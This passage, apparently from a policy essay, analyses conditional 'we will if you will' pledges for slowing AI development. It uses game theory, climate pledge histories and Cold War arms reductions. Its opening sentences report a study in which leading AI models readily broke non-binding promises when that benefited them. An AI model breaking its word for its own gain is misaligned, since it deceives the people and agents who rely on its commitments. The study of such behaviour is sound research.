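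*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that leading AI models readily broke non-binding promises when doing so benefited them. Agents played six kinds of one-shot game in which each announced an action and then chose privately, with no penalty for breaking its word. However, the experimenters assigned the promises, and agents might behave differently if they chose their own.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several mechanisms for giving players an incentive to cooperate. They told six AI models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Without any mechanism, the models achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. This rose to 59 per cent when the same players met repeatedly, and to 80 per cent when they could sign contracts that required payments for particular actions.

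The arrangement closest to a conditional commitment was a mediator, which reached 70 per cent on average. An agent could delegate its decision to the mediator, which might cooperate on its behalf if all the others had also delegated and defect if they had not. The agents designed the mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Results varied widely between models. Three scored above 85 per cent, while GPT-4o, the oldest, scored 24 per cent. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its best move but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

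A mediator removes the temptation to cheat because it makes the final choice after seeing who has delegated. For the same protection, two governments would have to give a third party real control over whether their developers may proceed, and neither could take that control back once the other had committed.

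## When joint commitments fall to the least ambitious party

When an arrangement needs every government's consent, the government that wants to do the least can hold the others to its own level. Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, described this in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious program", joint action goes no further than "the least enthusiastic party" will accept.

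Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, set out the three assumptions behind Underdal's law. Decisions need the consent of every state they apply to, governments choose by weighing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. The third assumption fits an AI race badly. A government that fears its rival may reject a deal that benefits both because the rival would gain more, so the least enthusiastic party may accept even less than Underdal's law implies.

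Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure can change a reluctant state's position. He later added that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement needs, have a veto in practice. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, for example, took effect even though the United States had rejected it.

A state can make a conditional pledge without the consent of others. But a pledge to do more "if all the others do" contains a unanimity rule, because the condition is not met if even one state refuses.

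### One holdout among three states

Suppose that three states make these pledges, in units of restraint:

- A will do 20, rising to 50 if all the others reach 30.
- B will do 10, rising to 30 on the same condition.
- C will never do more than 10.

C's refusal blocks both increments, and the states do 20, 10 and 10. The base pledges survive, so C does not drag A down to its own level, but it prevents 50 units of extra restraint. A and B can get round C by changing the condition to "if at least one other major party reaches 30":

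| Condition in A's and B's pledges | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the others reach 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| At least one other reaches 30, and both increments start together | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 |
| At least one other reaches 30, but A and B each wait for the other | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| At least one other reaches 30, and A's base pledge is 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

The third row shows that the new wording is not enough. Neither A's base pledge of 20 nor B's of 10 is high enough to trigger the other's increment. The binding, mutually conditional commitments that Heitzig and colleagues propose are one way to trigger both increments together. Otherwise, A can start the process with a base pledge of 30, which brings B up to 30 and then A up to 50.

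Letting C off leaves A and B to supply all 50 extra units, 30 from A and 20 from B. If a state gives up 1 for each unit it supplies and every state gains 0.7 from that unit, as in the earlier examples, the extra units bring each state 35, including C, which supplies none of them. If each state gained only 0.5 per unit, A would give up 30 to get 25 and would do better to stay at its base pledge.

The looser condition also removes C's reason to move. Under the strict condition, C could go from 10 to 30 and lead the others to add 50, so it would get back 49 for its extra 20. Under the looser one, A and B act anyway, and C would get back only 14 for the same 20. The strict condition is therefore better if C is bluffing, and the looser one is better if C will not move. A could hedge by promising 40 if one other state reaches 30 and 50 if both do. C would then still gain slightly by joining, getting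 back 21 for its extra 20.

In an AI race, A and B could accept this only if C were too far behind to overtake them while they held back.

Changing the wording does not help when there are only two decisive parties. If C is removed from the example and B is the one that will never exceed 10, "all the others" and "at least one other" both mean B, so A does 20 and B does 10 under either wording. The United States and China are close to this position, because neither government could treat the other as a minor holdout. A could still ask for less. If B were instead willing to do 20 but not 30, an offer with several steps would get some extra restraint from it, while an offer that starts at 30 would get none.

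### Other ways round a veto

Governments can sometimes replace the unanimity rule with majority voting. In the late 1980s, European Community talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled while every member had a veto, and agreement on an ambitious policy became possible after a change to majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz also cite figures showing that the formal rules of international environmental regimes call for unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but states use one or the other in 79 per cent. Majority voting doesn't help when there are only two states, because neither can outvote the other.

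Side payments work with any number of parties. When the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants, Britain was the least ambitious member. Other governments compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated, and it eventually gave way. Washington and Beijing could compensate each other, but one obvious form of compensation, access to advanced chips, would speed up the development the deal was meant to slow.

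A veto can also protect an ambitious agreement once it exists. Underdal's law assumes that if talks fail, each state decides for itself. If an earlier agreement would instead stay in force, the state that likes it most can block its repeal. Hovi and Sprinz cite the economic sanctions imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council could have vetoed them. Lifting them then required nine votes and no veto, so any permanent member could keep them in place.

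The invented AI pledge in the first section works the other way, because its cap expires at the end of 2030 and either state can then refuse to renew it. A cap with no end date, which a state could leave only after a proven breach, would protect the more willing state. But a hesitant government would have more reason not to sign, because it could not easily leave later.

The order of votes can matter too. Suppose A wants a strict cap, B wants a loose one, and both prefer either cap to none. If they vote on the loose cap first, A can reject it, knowing that B will then accept the strict cap rather than have none. If they vote on the strict cap first, B can do the same to A. This works only if nobody can bring back a rejected proposal. An organisation can impose that rule on its members, but two rival governments could ignore it.

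### Keeping the base pledge low

Conditional offers can also lower what states do on their own. Suppose A would do 20 in its own interest whatever happened. It might announce a base pledge of only 10 and move the other 10 into its conditional offer, so that the others lose more from a refusal. If B cuts its base pledge from 10 to 0 for the same reason, and C then blocks the increments, the three states do 10, 0 and 10, half of what they would have done without any bargaining. A could do 20 anyway, but other governments would then learn not to believe its threats.

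In the matching model described earlier, a state could raise its score from 80 to 108 by credibly threatening to do nothing. Conditions that depend on outside funding create a similar problem. A country paid to cut emissions has a reason not to act too effectively because, as Aklin and colleagues note, it may want the money to continue.

Surveys suggest that a low base pledge can backfire. In one experiment, people in major emitting countries chose which of two poorer countries should receive money and technology. The countries' pledges mixed conditional and unconditional emissions cuts in different proportions. Respondents mostly preferred a country with a fully unconditional pledge to one that promised the same total cut with a low unconditional base and a large conditional part.

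In another experiment, the researchers asked people about their own country's pledge. In most countries, respondents wanted unconditional action up to the level described as necessary to prevent dangerous warming. They favoured conditions only on action beyond that level, perhaps because they did not want their country to do more than its fair share.

These results are a reason not to keep the base pledge low, at least where public opinion matters. They may not apply to AI, because the respondents were not judging a military rival. Voters who believe their country is in a race might also see a large unconditional pledge as giving up.

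### When conditional offers raise the total

In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) later studied whether a conditional offer from one major economy could get the others to do more about climate change. They estimated that an emissions cut by any one of these economies would make it cheaper for the rest to cut theirs, which would widen the range of deals that all could accept. But these savings alone seemed too small to change any government's policy much. Trade in emissions permits could lower the total cost further, though it would also shift wealth between countries. Domestic politics tended to give extra weight to powerful groups that stood to lose.

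A rival's restraint might matter more in AI, where much of the downside of slowing down is the risk of falling behind. Domestic opposition would remain, because chipmakers and AI investors could lose a great deal from a slowdown.

Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments*, tested conditional promises in laboratory groups of one leader and three followers. They found that a leader's promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if carrying it out would substantially affect the followers' welfare. Both effects were significant only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

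That last result is awkward for the United States. If Chinese officials suspect that a slowdown would protect the American lead, they would have reason to discount even a credible American promise.

### Binding everyone to the lowest proposal

Some economists accept that the least ambitious party will set the level, so they try to give that party a reason to aim high. In their scheme, each state proposes a single level for everybody, and the lowest proposal binds them all. Supporters call this "I will if you will", and most want to use it to set a minimum carbon price.

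Suppose ten countries have 10 units each. Supplying a unit lowers the supplier's payoff by 1 and raises every country's payoff, including the supplier's, by 0.2, so a country that supplies one alone loses 0.8. Under the minimum rule, if the country with the lowest proposal raises it by 1, every country supplies one more unit. That country gives up 1 and gets back 2. A high proposal is also safe, because no country has to supply more than the lowest proposal. So even a completely selfish country does best to propose the full 10. With two countries, the rule amounts to one-for-one matching.

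The minimum rule also removes the reason to keep a base pledge low. Under ordinary pledges, a country that understates what it is willing to do lowers only its own burden. Under the minimum rule, it also lowers every other country's effort, and it loses more from that than it gains by doing less itself.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared this rule with two alternatives in an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. In the main versions, groups of four played a public goods game whose players differed in resources, costs and benefits. They first chose whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined exchanged proposals for three minutes, and then all four decided how much to invest.

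In some groups, each negotiator committed only itself, roughly as in the Paris Agreement. In others, the negotiators had to agree unanimously on a package with a separate amount for each of them, which resembles the early Kyoto talks. The remaining groups used the minimum rule. The researchers ran each design with and without enforcement, and measured the results as a percentage of the best total for the group:

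| | Individual pledges | Tailored package | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised, with enforcement | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Invested, with enforcement | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Promised, without enforcement | 65 | 25 | 78 |
| Invested, without enforcement | 34 | 34 | 52 |

Between 82 and 89 per cent of players joined the negotiations in every version, although they could have stayed out and profited from the others' promises. Enforcement raised investment most under the minimum rule, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for individual pledges and 14 for tailored packages. Without enforcement, even players under the minimum rule invested far less than they had promised. Two governments that could not inspect each other's data centres should expect a similar or larger shortfall.

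Tailored packages did badly mainly because only 43 per cent of those negotiations ended in agreement. Those that did reached 87 per cent of the best level. When all four players had identical resources and payoffs, which made an equal split the obvious answer, tailored packages did about as well as the minimum rule (58 and 57 per cent). Setting different duties for different states gives negotiators more to disagree about, even though it might seem a good way to satisfy a reluctant party.

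The United States and China would have trouble finding an equal split. A cap of 10^27 operations per training run is as simple as a carbon price, but it would be more restrictive for whichever country had more chips. Equal percentage cuts in computation would preserve the leader's advantage. The two governments would have to agree on which kind of equality they wanted before the minimum rule could help them.

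The minimum rule remedies free-riding but does little about a party that truly wants less. In the Munich game, every player stood to gain from a high common level. If C from the three-state example took part and proposed 10, the rule would bind A and B to only 10, and they would fall back on their base pledges. Coordination is easier with only two parties when both want restraint. In laboratory "weakest link" games, where the smallest contribution sets everyone's result, pairs usually reach high levels and larger groups often do not. But if one of the two parties wants little restraint, the other has no one else to work with.

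### Starting with a few states

Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that among 192 countries some will always oppose an ambitious climate policy. They suggest that a "climate club" of the main players, such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, first agree on a carbon price. The club could later draw in others with border taxes and financial support. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, likewise thought governments could overcome Underdal's law only by negotiating in smaller groups of the most important countries.

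In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argued that a group can cooperate more deeply if it begins with the states that want the most cooperation and admits the rest over time. Hovi and Sprinz's point about defaults suggests why this could work. A state that joins late has to accept a demanding rule that it could have blocked as a founder.

The states that want the strictest limits on AI may not be the ones whose participation matters most. A club of these states could agree quickly, but it would restrain little AI development if the leading developers were all elsewhere. Together, the United States and China could restrain most frontier development, but each would still have a veto over the terms. The club could try to influence them from outside, for instance by admitting to its markets only AI systems whose developers respect its limits. That would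 work only if developers valued access to those markets more than freedom from the limits.

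## Conditional climate pledges and whether they were triggered

Around the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, several governments promised to cut their emissions further by 2020 if other countries made similar efforts. A matching pledge on AI likewise depends on what rivals and partners do. None of the higher targets described below had taken effect by 2014, and the European Union's was still not in effect in 2020.

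### The European Union's 30 per cent offer

The EU's base pledge was to cut its emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. In December 2008 its leaders committed to a 30 per cent cut as part of a global agreement, on two conditions. Other developed countries had to promise "comparable emission reductions", and the more advanced developing countries had to contribute in line with their responsibilities and capabilities. The text gave no figure for either condition.

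The leaders would also judge for themselves whether their conditions had been met. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (October 2009) described the EU as "committed to take a decision to move to a 30% reduction". Even if other countries did what the EU asked, the higher target would still need approval from the governments that would have to pay for it.

The EU withdrew the offer when the Copenhagen summit opened on 7 December, Chaffin and Harvey (2009) reported in the *Financial Times*. The EU considered other countries' proposals inadequate and hoped to spur them to do more. After the summit, it told the United Nations that the offer still stood. edie quoted Britain's climate secretary, Ed Miliband, as saying the 30 per cent goal "has always been and remains conditional on others showing similar ambition".

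In May 2010, the European Commission concluded in *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) that "the conditions set are clearly not met". According to AFP's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* (2010), Germany, France and others had objected the day before to a deeper cut without a global deal. A draft that AFP had seen a week earlier did not contain the sentence about the conditions.

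The verdict that the condition had not been met was reasonable, although its timing looks suspicious. The EU held that developed countries as a group should cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels, and a later estimate put their combined pledges at only 12 to 18 per cent.

The recession made the EU's conditional 30 per cent target much cheaper to meet. By 2009, EU emissions were already about 14 per cent below their 1990 level. In 2008, the Commission had expected the unconditional 20 per cent target to cost at least €70 billion a year by 2020. It later estimated €48 billion for 20 per cent and €81 billion for 30 per cent. The conditional target would therefore cost only €11 billion more than governments had accepted for the unconditional one. The Commission cautioned that companies also had less money to invest. The European Parliament wanted to move to 30 per cent, but the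 target stayed at 20 per cent.

EU emissions in 2019 were 26 per cent below the 1990 level, according to the European Union's *Submission on pre-2020 Ambition and Implementation* (2020). In 2010 the Commission had calculated that the conditional 30 per cent target would require a cut of 25 per cent within the EU, with saved-up permits and foreign carbon credits covering the rest. The EU therefore made roughly the domestic cut that it had offered in exchange for commitments from others, though the offer had gained it little. *Copenhagen* (2010), a report by the campaign group Sandbag from just after the summit, had already concluded that using the conditional target to win commitments from others "has not delivered".

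### Australia's three steps

Australia promised to cut emissions to 5 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020 whatever others did, and to go as far as 15 or 25 per cent under certain conditions. These were far more precise than the EU's. An independent public body, the Climate Change Authority, also checked them one by one. The Climate Change Authority's *Global action and Australia's role* (2014) gives both the conditions and its findings. (The concentrations are for all greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, in parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent.)

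| Step | Main conditions | The Authority's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 5% | Clear targets from advanced economies and verifiable action by China and India; credible commitments; clear rules on accounting and carbon markets | Met |
| 15% | An international agreement; a path to 510–540 parts per million; advanced economies together 15–25% below 1990 | Unclear: the world was heading for about 550, and advanced economies for 12–18% |
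| 25% | A path to 450 parts per million or lower; advanced economies together at least 25% below 1990; global emissions peaking by 2020 | Not met |

Even with this much detail, people disagreed about what the conditions were. Several business groups told the Authority that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had not been met, mainly because large developing economies had not promised substantial restraint. The Authority replied that this was a condition for 15 per cent but not for the first step beyond 5 per cent. It also responded to a common but mistaken belief that the conditions required a legally binding treaty. It accepted that reasonable readers could disagree about the 15 per cent step, partly because the estimates were uncertain.

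The Authority recommended a cut of at least 15 per cent, based on climate science and other countries' efforts as well as the official conditions. In *Statement*, Bernie Fraser (2014), who chaired the Authority, put the cost of moving from 5 per cent to the recommended target at between A$210 million and A$850 million if Australia bought all the extra cuts abroad.

The International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review* reported that the Australian government said it would not change its target. The government had already introduced a bill to abolish the Climate Change Authority. In a later report, the Authority reviewed newer evidence and again found that the conditions for going some way beyond 5 per cent had been met.

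However, the government had not broken its word. Its policy was that it "will not increase" the target above 5 per cent until the first set of conditions held, which did not promise an increase once they did. The 15 per cent pledge was similarly loose, because a cut of 6 per cent would satisfy an offer of "up to" 15 per cent. A matching pledge on AI would need to commit the country to act if its conditions were met.

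### Norway, Japan and New Zealand

UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2011) and its 2014 edition list the offers of three other countries. Neither edition names an outside judge, which left each government to decide for itself whether its conditions had been met.

| Country | Base pledge for 2020 | Conditional target | Condition | Who judged | What happened |
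|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% below 1990 | 30% | Comparable cuts by developed countries; adequate contributions by developing ones | EU leaders, with advice from the Commission | The Commission found the condition unmet in 2010; the target stayed at 20% |
| Australia | 5% below 2000 | Up to 15%, or 25% | Global action, with figures for the 15% and 25% steps | The government, with advice from the Authority | The Authority found the first step's conditions met; the government kept 5% |
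| Norway | 30% below 1990 | 40% | A global agreement in which major emitters make cuts in line with a 2°C limit | Nobody named | Still conditional in 2014 |
| Japan | None | 25% below 1990 | A "fair and effective" framework with all major economies and ambitious targets | Nobody named | Japan replaced it with 3.8% below 2005 |
| New Zealand | None at first, later 5% below 1990 | 10–20% | A global agreement that passes five tests | Nobody named | Still conditional in 2014 |

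Japan's case shows the danger of making only a conditional pledge. Its entire 25 per cent target depended on other countries, so it had no unconditional promise to fall back on when it set a weaker one. The new target took no account of nuclear power, whose future Japan was still reviewing after the 2011 nuclear disaster. New Zealand also began with only a conditional pledge, but later added an unconditional one of 5 per cent, half the lower end of its conditional range.

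Some conditions had little to do with other countries' efforts. Two of New Zealand's five conditions concerned the rules for counting forests and land use, and access to a broad carbon market. Russia offered a cut of 15 to 25 per cent, depending partly on how much credit it got for its forests. Other countries could match a pledge with conditions like these in full and still not trigger it.

The pledges also depended on one another. Switzerland, for example, offered to go from 20 to 30 per cent on the same terms as the EU. The EU and Switzerland were therefore each among the "other developed countries" whose effort the other was waiting for, and neither text made clear whether a conditional offer counted as a commitment. A mechanism that triggered both increases together could have solved that problem, but it would not have been enough, because it would not have made the American offer any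 larger. The United States had offered about 17 per cent below its 2005 level, in line with a climate bill then before Congress, and Canada had tied its own target to the American one.

The offers were hard to compare because the EU measured its cuts from 1990, Australia from 2000 and the United States from 2005. Governments held a workshop in May 2012 to clear up such questions. Abdul Aziz reported in *Need for certainty, clarity and consistency over Annex 1 emission reductions* that the workshop showed how little certainty, clarity or consistency there was in the numbers. Two countries exchanging limits on AI could avoid this problem by agreeing on a unit and a starting date before making offers.

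### Pledges that depend on support

Under the Paris Agreement, most conditional pledges depend on money, technology or training from richer countries. In 2019, Devpolicy counted 136 countries with such pledges. In 2023, Aklin and colleagues listed more than 120 countries whose current pledges explicitly depended on finance or on other countries' climate policies.

The size of the conditional part varies widely. The Democratic Republic of the Congo promised a cut of 21 per cent below business as usual by 2030, of which 19 points were conditional. Belarus promised at least 35 per cent on its own and 40 per cent with international finance. Mexico's increase from 25 to 40 per cent depended on a working international carbon market as well as on money and technical cooperation. Equatorial Guinea required support to be "favourable, predictable" and distortions in existing market mechanisms to be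 corrected, and it would be hard to determine when those conditions had been met.

The support these countries ask for would cost far more than donors have offered. Developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. According to Devpolicy, that sum would pay for all the wholly conditional contributions but only about 23 per cent of the cost of the partly conditional ones, even if donors spent it on nothing else. The money was also slow to arrive. Climate finance for developing countries reached $71.2 billion in 2017, according to the European Union's submission.

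The UNFCCC's 2024 estimate puts world emissions in 2030 below their 2019 level if these conditions are met and above it if they are not. *Conditional NDCs Must Unlock Ambition*, an older article in the campaigners' newsletter ECO, estimated the conditional parts of the pledges at 2.4 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030, more than four times what Australia emitted in 2012.

Clear cases of a support condition being met are hard to find, partly because donors fund particular projects over many years and rarely link a payment to the conditional part of a country's pledge. Without such a link, a government has no obvious moment to announce that its condition has been met. Devpolicy recommended that donors start linking payments to conditional pledges.

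Sometimes the conditional part of a pledge shrinks because the unconditional part grows. For 2020, Indonesia promised to cut emissions 26 per cent below business as usual on its own and 41 per cent with support. For 2030 it promised 29 and 41 per cent. If the two baselines were comparable, Indonesia had made three of the 15 conditional points unconditional, while the total stayed the same. By 2014 Germany and Britain had gone further, with domestic targets for 2020 of 40 and 34 per cent. Both exceeded the EU's unconditional target of 20 per cent and even the joint 30 per cent that the EU was still offering only if other countries acted.

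### How the public reacts to a conditional pledge

A conditional offer might work by changing public opinion in other countries. Voters who learn that a foreign government will do more if theirs does too could pressure their own leaders. Aklin and colleagues tested this in October 2021, the week before the Glasgow climate summit, with more than 10,000 people in ten countries: the United States, China, India, Japan, Germany, Britain, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa. They ran three experiments and registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

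In the first, they told respondents that countries needed to cut emissions by an average of 30 per cent by 2030 and asked what their own country should promise. Later in the survey, respondents learned of an invented pledge by another country and answered again. The researchers set each pledge relative to the respondent's first answer. Someone who had answered 30 per cent would see one of these:

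| The other country promises | Effect on the cut that respondents wanted from their own country |
|---|---|
| 20% | Lower |
| 20%, plus 10 points if others do the same | Lower |
| 30% | (Point of comparison) |
| 30%, plus 10 points if others do the same | No increase |
| 40% | Slightly higher |

Only the larger unconditional pledge made people want more from their own government. When the last 10 points of the same 30 per cent pledge were conditional, people wanted less. Whether respondents considered the other country similar to their own made no consistent difference. The researchers excluded German respondents from this analysis because a coding error had prevented those respondents from seeing all the versions.

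The other two experiments, whose main results are in the previous section, asked people to choose between two pledges, made either by developing countries seeking aid or by their own country. Each pledge included an unconditional cut of 0 to 50 per cent, and some added a conditional 10 points. The researchers could therefore compare, for instance, an unconditional 30 per cent cut with a 20 per cent cut plus a conditional 10 points. For pledges by people's own country, making the last 10 points of a high total conditional raised support by about 5 percentage points.

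Conditions therefore seem to appeal more to voters at home than to those abroad. One possible reason, for which Aklin and colleagues cite Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg's *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), is that a conditional pledge may suggest its maker is not very committed. They also mention research on the Paris Agreement, which found that countries made more ambitious pledges when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners merely made bigger pledges.

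The first experiment is a weak test of matching, though. The researchers asked people what they wanted after hearing of an offer, but not whether they would accept a deal in which both countries did 10 points more. Many respondents may also have misunderstood the offers. The researchers described a country that would cut 20 per cent, or 30 if others acted, and asked what it would do if nobody else acted. Only 68 per cent chose the right answer from two options, although the results were much the same among those who answered correctly. Foreign governments may also respond to an offer that their voters ignore, particularly on AI, where officials worry more than the public about exactly what a rival is promising.

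### Why the offers went unused

Vague conditions were part of the problem, but Australia's experience suggests they were not the main one. Its Climate Change Authority found that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had been met, but the target did not change. The conditions for the 15 per cent target were more precise, but the Authority could not say whether they had been met, partly because nobody could measure the world's path to 510 or 540 parts per million with much confidence. An AI commitment conditional on the number of data centres inspected would be easier to check than one conditional on a forecast of atmospheric concentrations.

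A self-interested judge is a better explanation, although the two main cases point to different faults. EU governments influenced the wording of their own verdict, but an independent judge would probably have reached the same one. Australia had an independent judge, but the government could ignore its findings. A state that wants rivals to rely on its offer has to give up control over both the finding and its consequences, for example by passing a law that raises the target automatically.

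Changes of government also mattered, and could help or hurt. The Australian government that rejected the Authority's advice had won office on a promise to repeal the country's carbon price, according to AFP's *Climate body says Australia emissions target 'not credible'* (2014). In Britain, Miliband had defended the EU's condition, but the coalition that took over in May 2010 wanted the EU to adopt the 30 per cent target unconditionally. Conditional pledges are especially exposed to elections because years may pass between the offer and the event that triggers it.

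It is harder to know whether governments ever meant to honour their offers. Germany was the strongest supporter of keeping the 30 per cent target as a bargaining chip, according to *Climate commissioner Connie Hedegaard claims that economic crisis has made it cheaper* (Adam and Traynor, 2010), and it may have sincerely intended to adopt the target if other countries met the EU's terms. But Italy and the EU's eastern members opposed committing to 30 per cent, so an unmet condition suited them. The EU never had to choose between these views, because other countries never came close to meeting its terms. Australia did have to decide whether to take its lowest conditional step, and it stayed at 5 per cent.

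The offers were also small compared with what the EU and Australia wanted in return. The EU's 27 members produced about 13 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 1990, so cutting their emissions by another 10 per cent of the 1990 level would have removed about 1.3 per cent of that year's world total. In return, the EU wanted new commitments from every other developed country and from the largest developing ones. Australia produced about 1.3 per cent of the world's emissions, and raising its cut from 5 to 25 per cent would have removed roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the world total. No large emitter had much reason to change its energy policy for reductions this small. Helland, Hovi and Sælen similarly found in laboratory experiments that a leader's promise worked only if it made a substantial difference to the followers. An American or Chinese offer on AI would matter much more to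 the other country, because each country's main worry about slowing down is what the other will do.

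## What a conditional offer tells a rival

An American or Chinese offer to slow down AI could make the other country less afraid, but only if the other government believed it. A government that wanted to win the race might also say "we will if you will", either because it expected a refusal and wanted to look reasonable or because it hoped its rival would slow down first. An offer therefore works as a signal of a government's intentions only if a government that wants to win the race is less likely to make it than one that is willing to slow down.

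### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose that A likes mutual restraint best but fears being the only one to hold back. Its payoffs are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | −4 |
| A races | 2 | 0 |

A does not know whether B is restrained and will hold back, or aggressive and will race whatever A does. If A thinks B is restrained with probability p, holding back is worth 3p − 4(1 − p) to A on average, and racing is worth 2p. Holding back is better only if p is above 0.8. If p is 0.5, holding back is worth −0.5 and racing is worth 1, so A races.

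A can revise its estimate of whether B is restrained after seeing what B does. Of 100 possible versions of B, say 50 are restrained and 50 are aggressive. If 60 per cent of the restrained versions and 10 per cent of the aggressive ones would take a first step that requires sacrifice, 35 versions take it, 30 of them restrained. A's trust rises to 30/35, or about 0.86, which is enough for A to hold back.

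| What B does | Restrained types that do it | Aggressive types that do it | A's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an offer that costs nothing | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Takes a costly first step | 60% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Could take the costly step but does not | 40% | 90% | 0.31 |

The offer alone doesn't change A's view of B, because both types are equally likely to make it. But if A expects most restrained states to take the step, a restrained B that doesn't take it will look more dangerous to A than before.

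One step may not be enough between governments that deeply distrust each other. If A's trust started at 0.1, the same costly step would raise it only to 0.4. A second, equally informative step would raise it to 0.8, where A would be indifferent between holding back and racing.

### Why cost alone may not be enough

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed an influential model of this process, which he calls reassurance. He found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

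In the example, suppose B's step would persuade A to hold back. A restrained B would then get 3 instead of the 0 it gets from a mutual race, so it would accept a loss of up to 3 to take the step. An aggressive B would race while A held back. If that is worth 2 to it, a step with a loss of 2.5 deters the aggressive B but not the restrained one. If it is worth 10, the aggressive B would accept a larger loss than the restrained B would, so A can't tell them apart by any step with the same loss for both.

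A government that thinks the winner of an AI race will dominate the world can reassure others only by taking a step that would set back an aggressive state more than a restrained one. Paying money into a neutral fund would not reassure them, because it costs both types of state the same. Admitting foreign inspectors to the largest data centres might, because a restrained state would give up only some secrecy, while an aggressive state could lose its chance to race unnoticed.

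Offensive realists doubt that signals can do much, because they think states must assume the worst about each other. Other scholars argue that peaceful states can always find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports a laboratory test of Kydd's model that strongly supported the direction of the effects he predicted. That is encouraging, but laboratory participants risk far less than a government that misjudges a rival.

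### When fear spirals

In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice for a greedy state is to deter it by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve. A state that mistakes an insecure rival for a greedy one and follows this advice can cause the hostility it meant to prevent.

Jervis describes how governments fail to see that their defensive measures can frighten a rival. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it was showing a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way takes its rival's fear as proof of bad intentions. It arms further, the rival does the same, and each becomes surer that the other is hostile.

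The opposite mistake can be worse. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s worried so much about needless conflict that they treated Hitler's grievances as limited.

Glaser's earlier article *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises Jervis's argument that how bad the spiral gets depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether weapons for one look different from weapons for the other. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds software flaws can help a country repair its own networks or break into a rival's, so a government cannot show that its intentions are defensive just by pointing to what it is building.

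A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, Jervis writes, and need not race for fear that the rival will. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Governments that take the second view of AI will need much stronger reassurance.

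### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood thought the habit of responding in kind, which drove the arms race, could also reverse it. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, he told a meeting at the university that the great powers were already geared to respond to each other's moves. His 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, set out a strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

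One side announces a small conciliatory step, then takes it without waiting for a deal and invites the other side to respond. If the other side does, the next step can be larger, according to Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*. Osgood wanted the steps to vary in kind and each side to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so that no single step would leave it defenceless.

In GRIT, unlike in a plain matching offer, one state moves first. Its first step gives the rival evidence about that state, and the rival's response gives evidence about the rival. According to the Belfer Center, President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he announced in 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

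### The 1991 presidential nuclear initiatives

One exchange of this kind came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American tactical nuclear weapons, mostly short-range weapons for use in battle, without waiting for Moscow to agree. As he later put it, he "challenged the Soviet leadership to go down the same road with us" (Bush, 1992, *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*).

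Bush phoned the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, shortly before the speech, and Gorbachev phoned back with his reply eight days later, on 5 October, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). Most of the details below come from Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018).

| | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
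|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons | Destroy all ground-launched weapons; take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines; cut the stock of gravity bombs by about two thirds | Largely the same; President Yeltsin confirmed the promises in 1992 and slightly deepened them |
| Original deadline | 1998 | 2000 |
| Completed | 2003 | Probably 2006 or 2007 |

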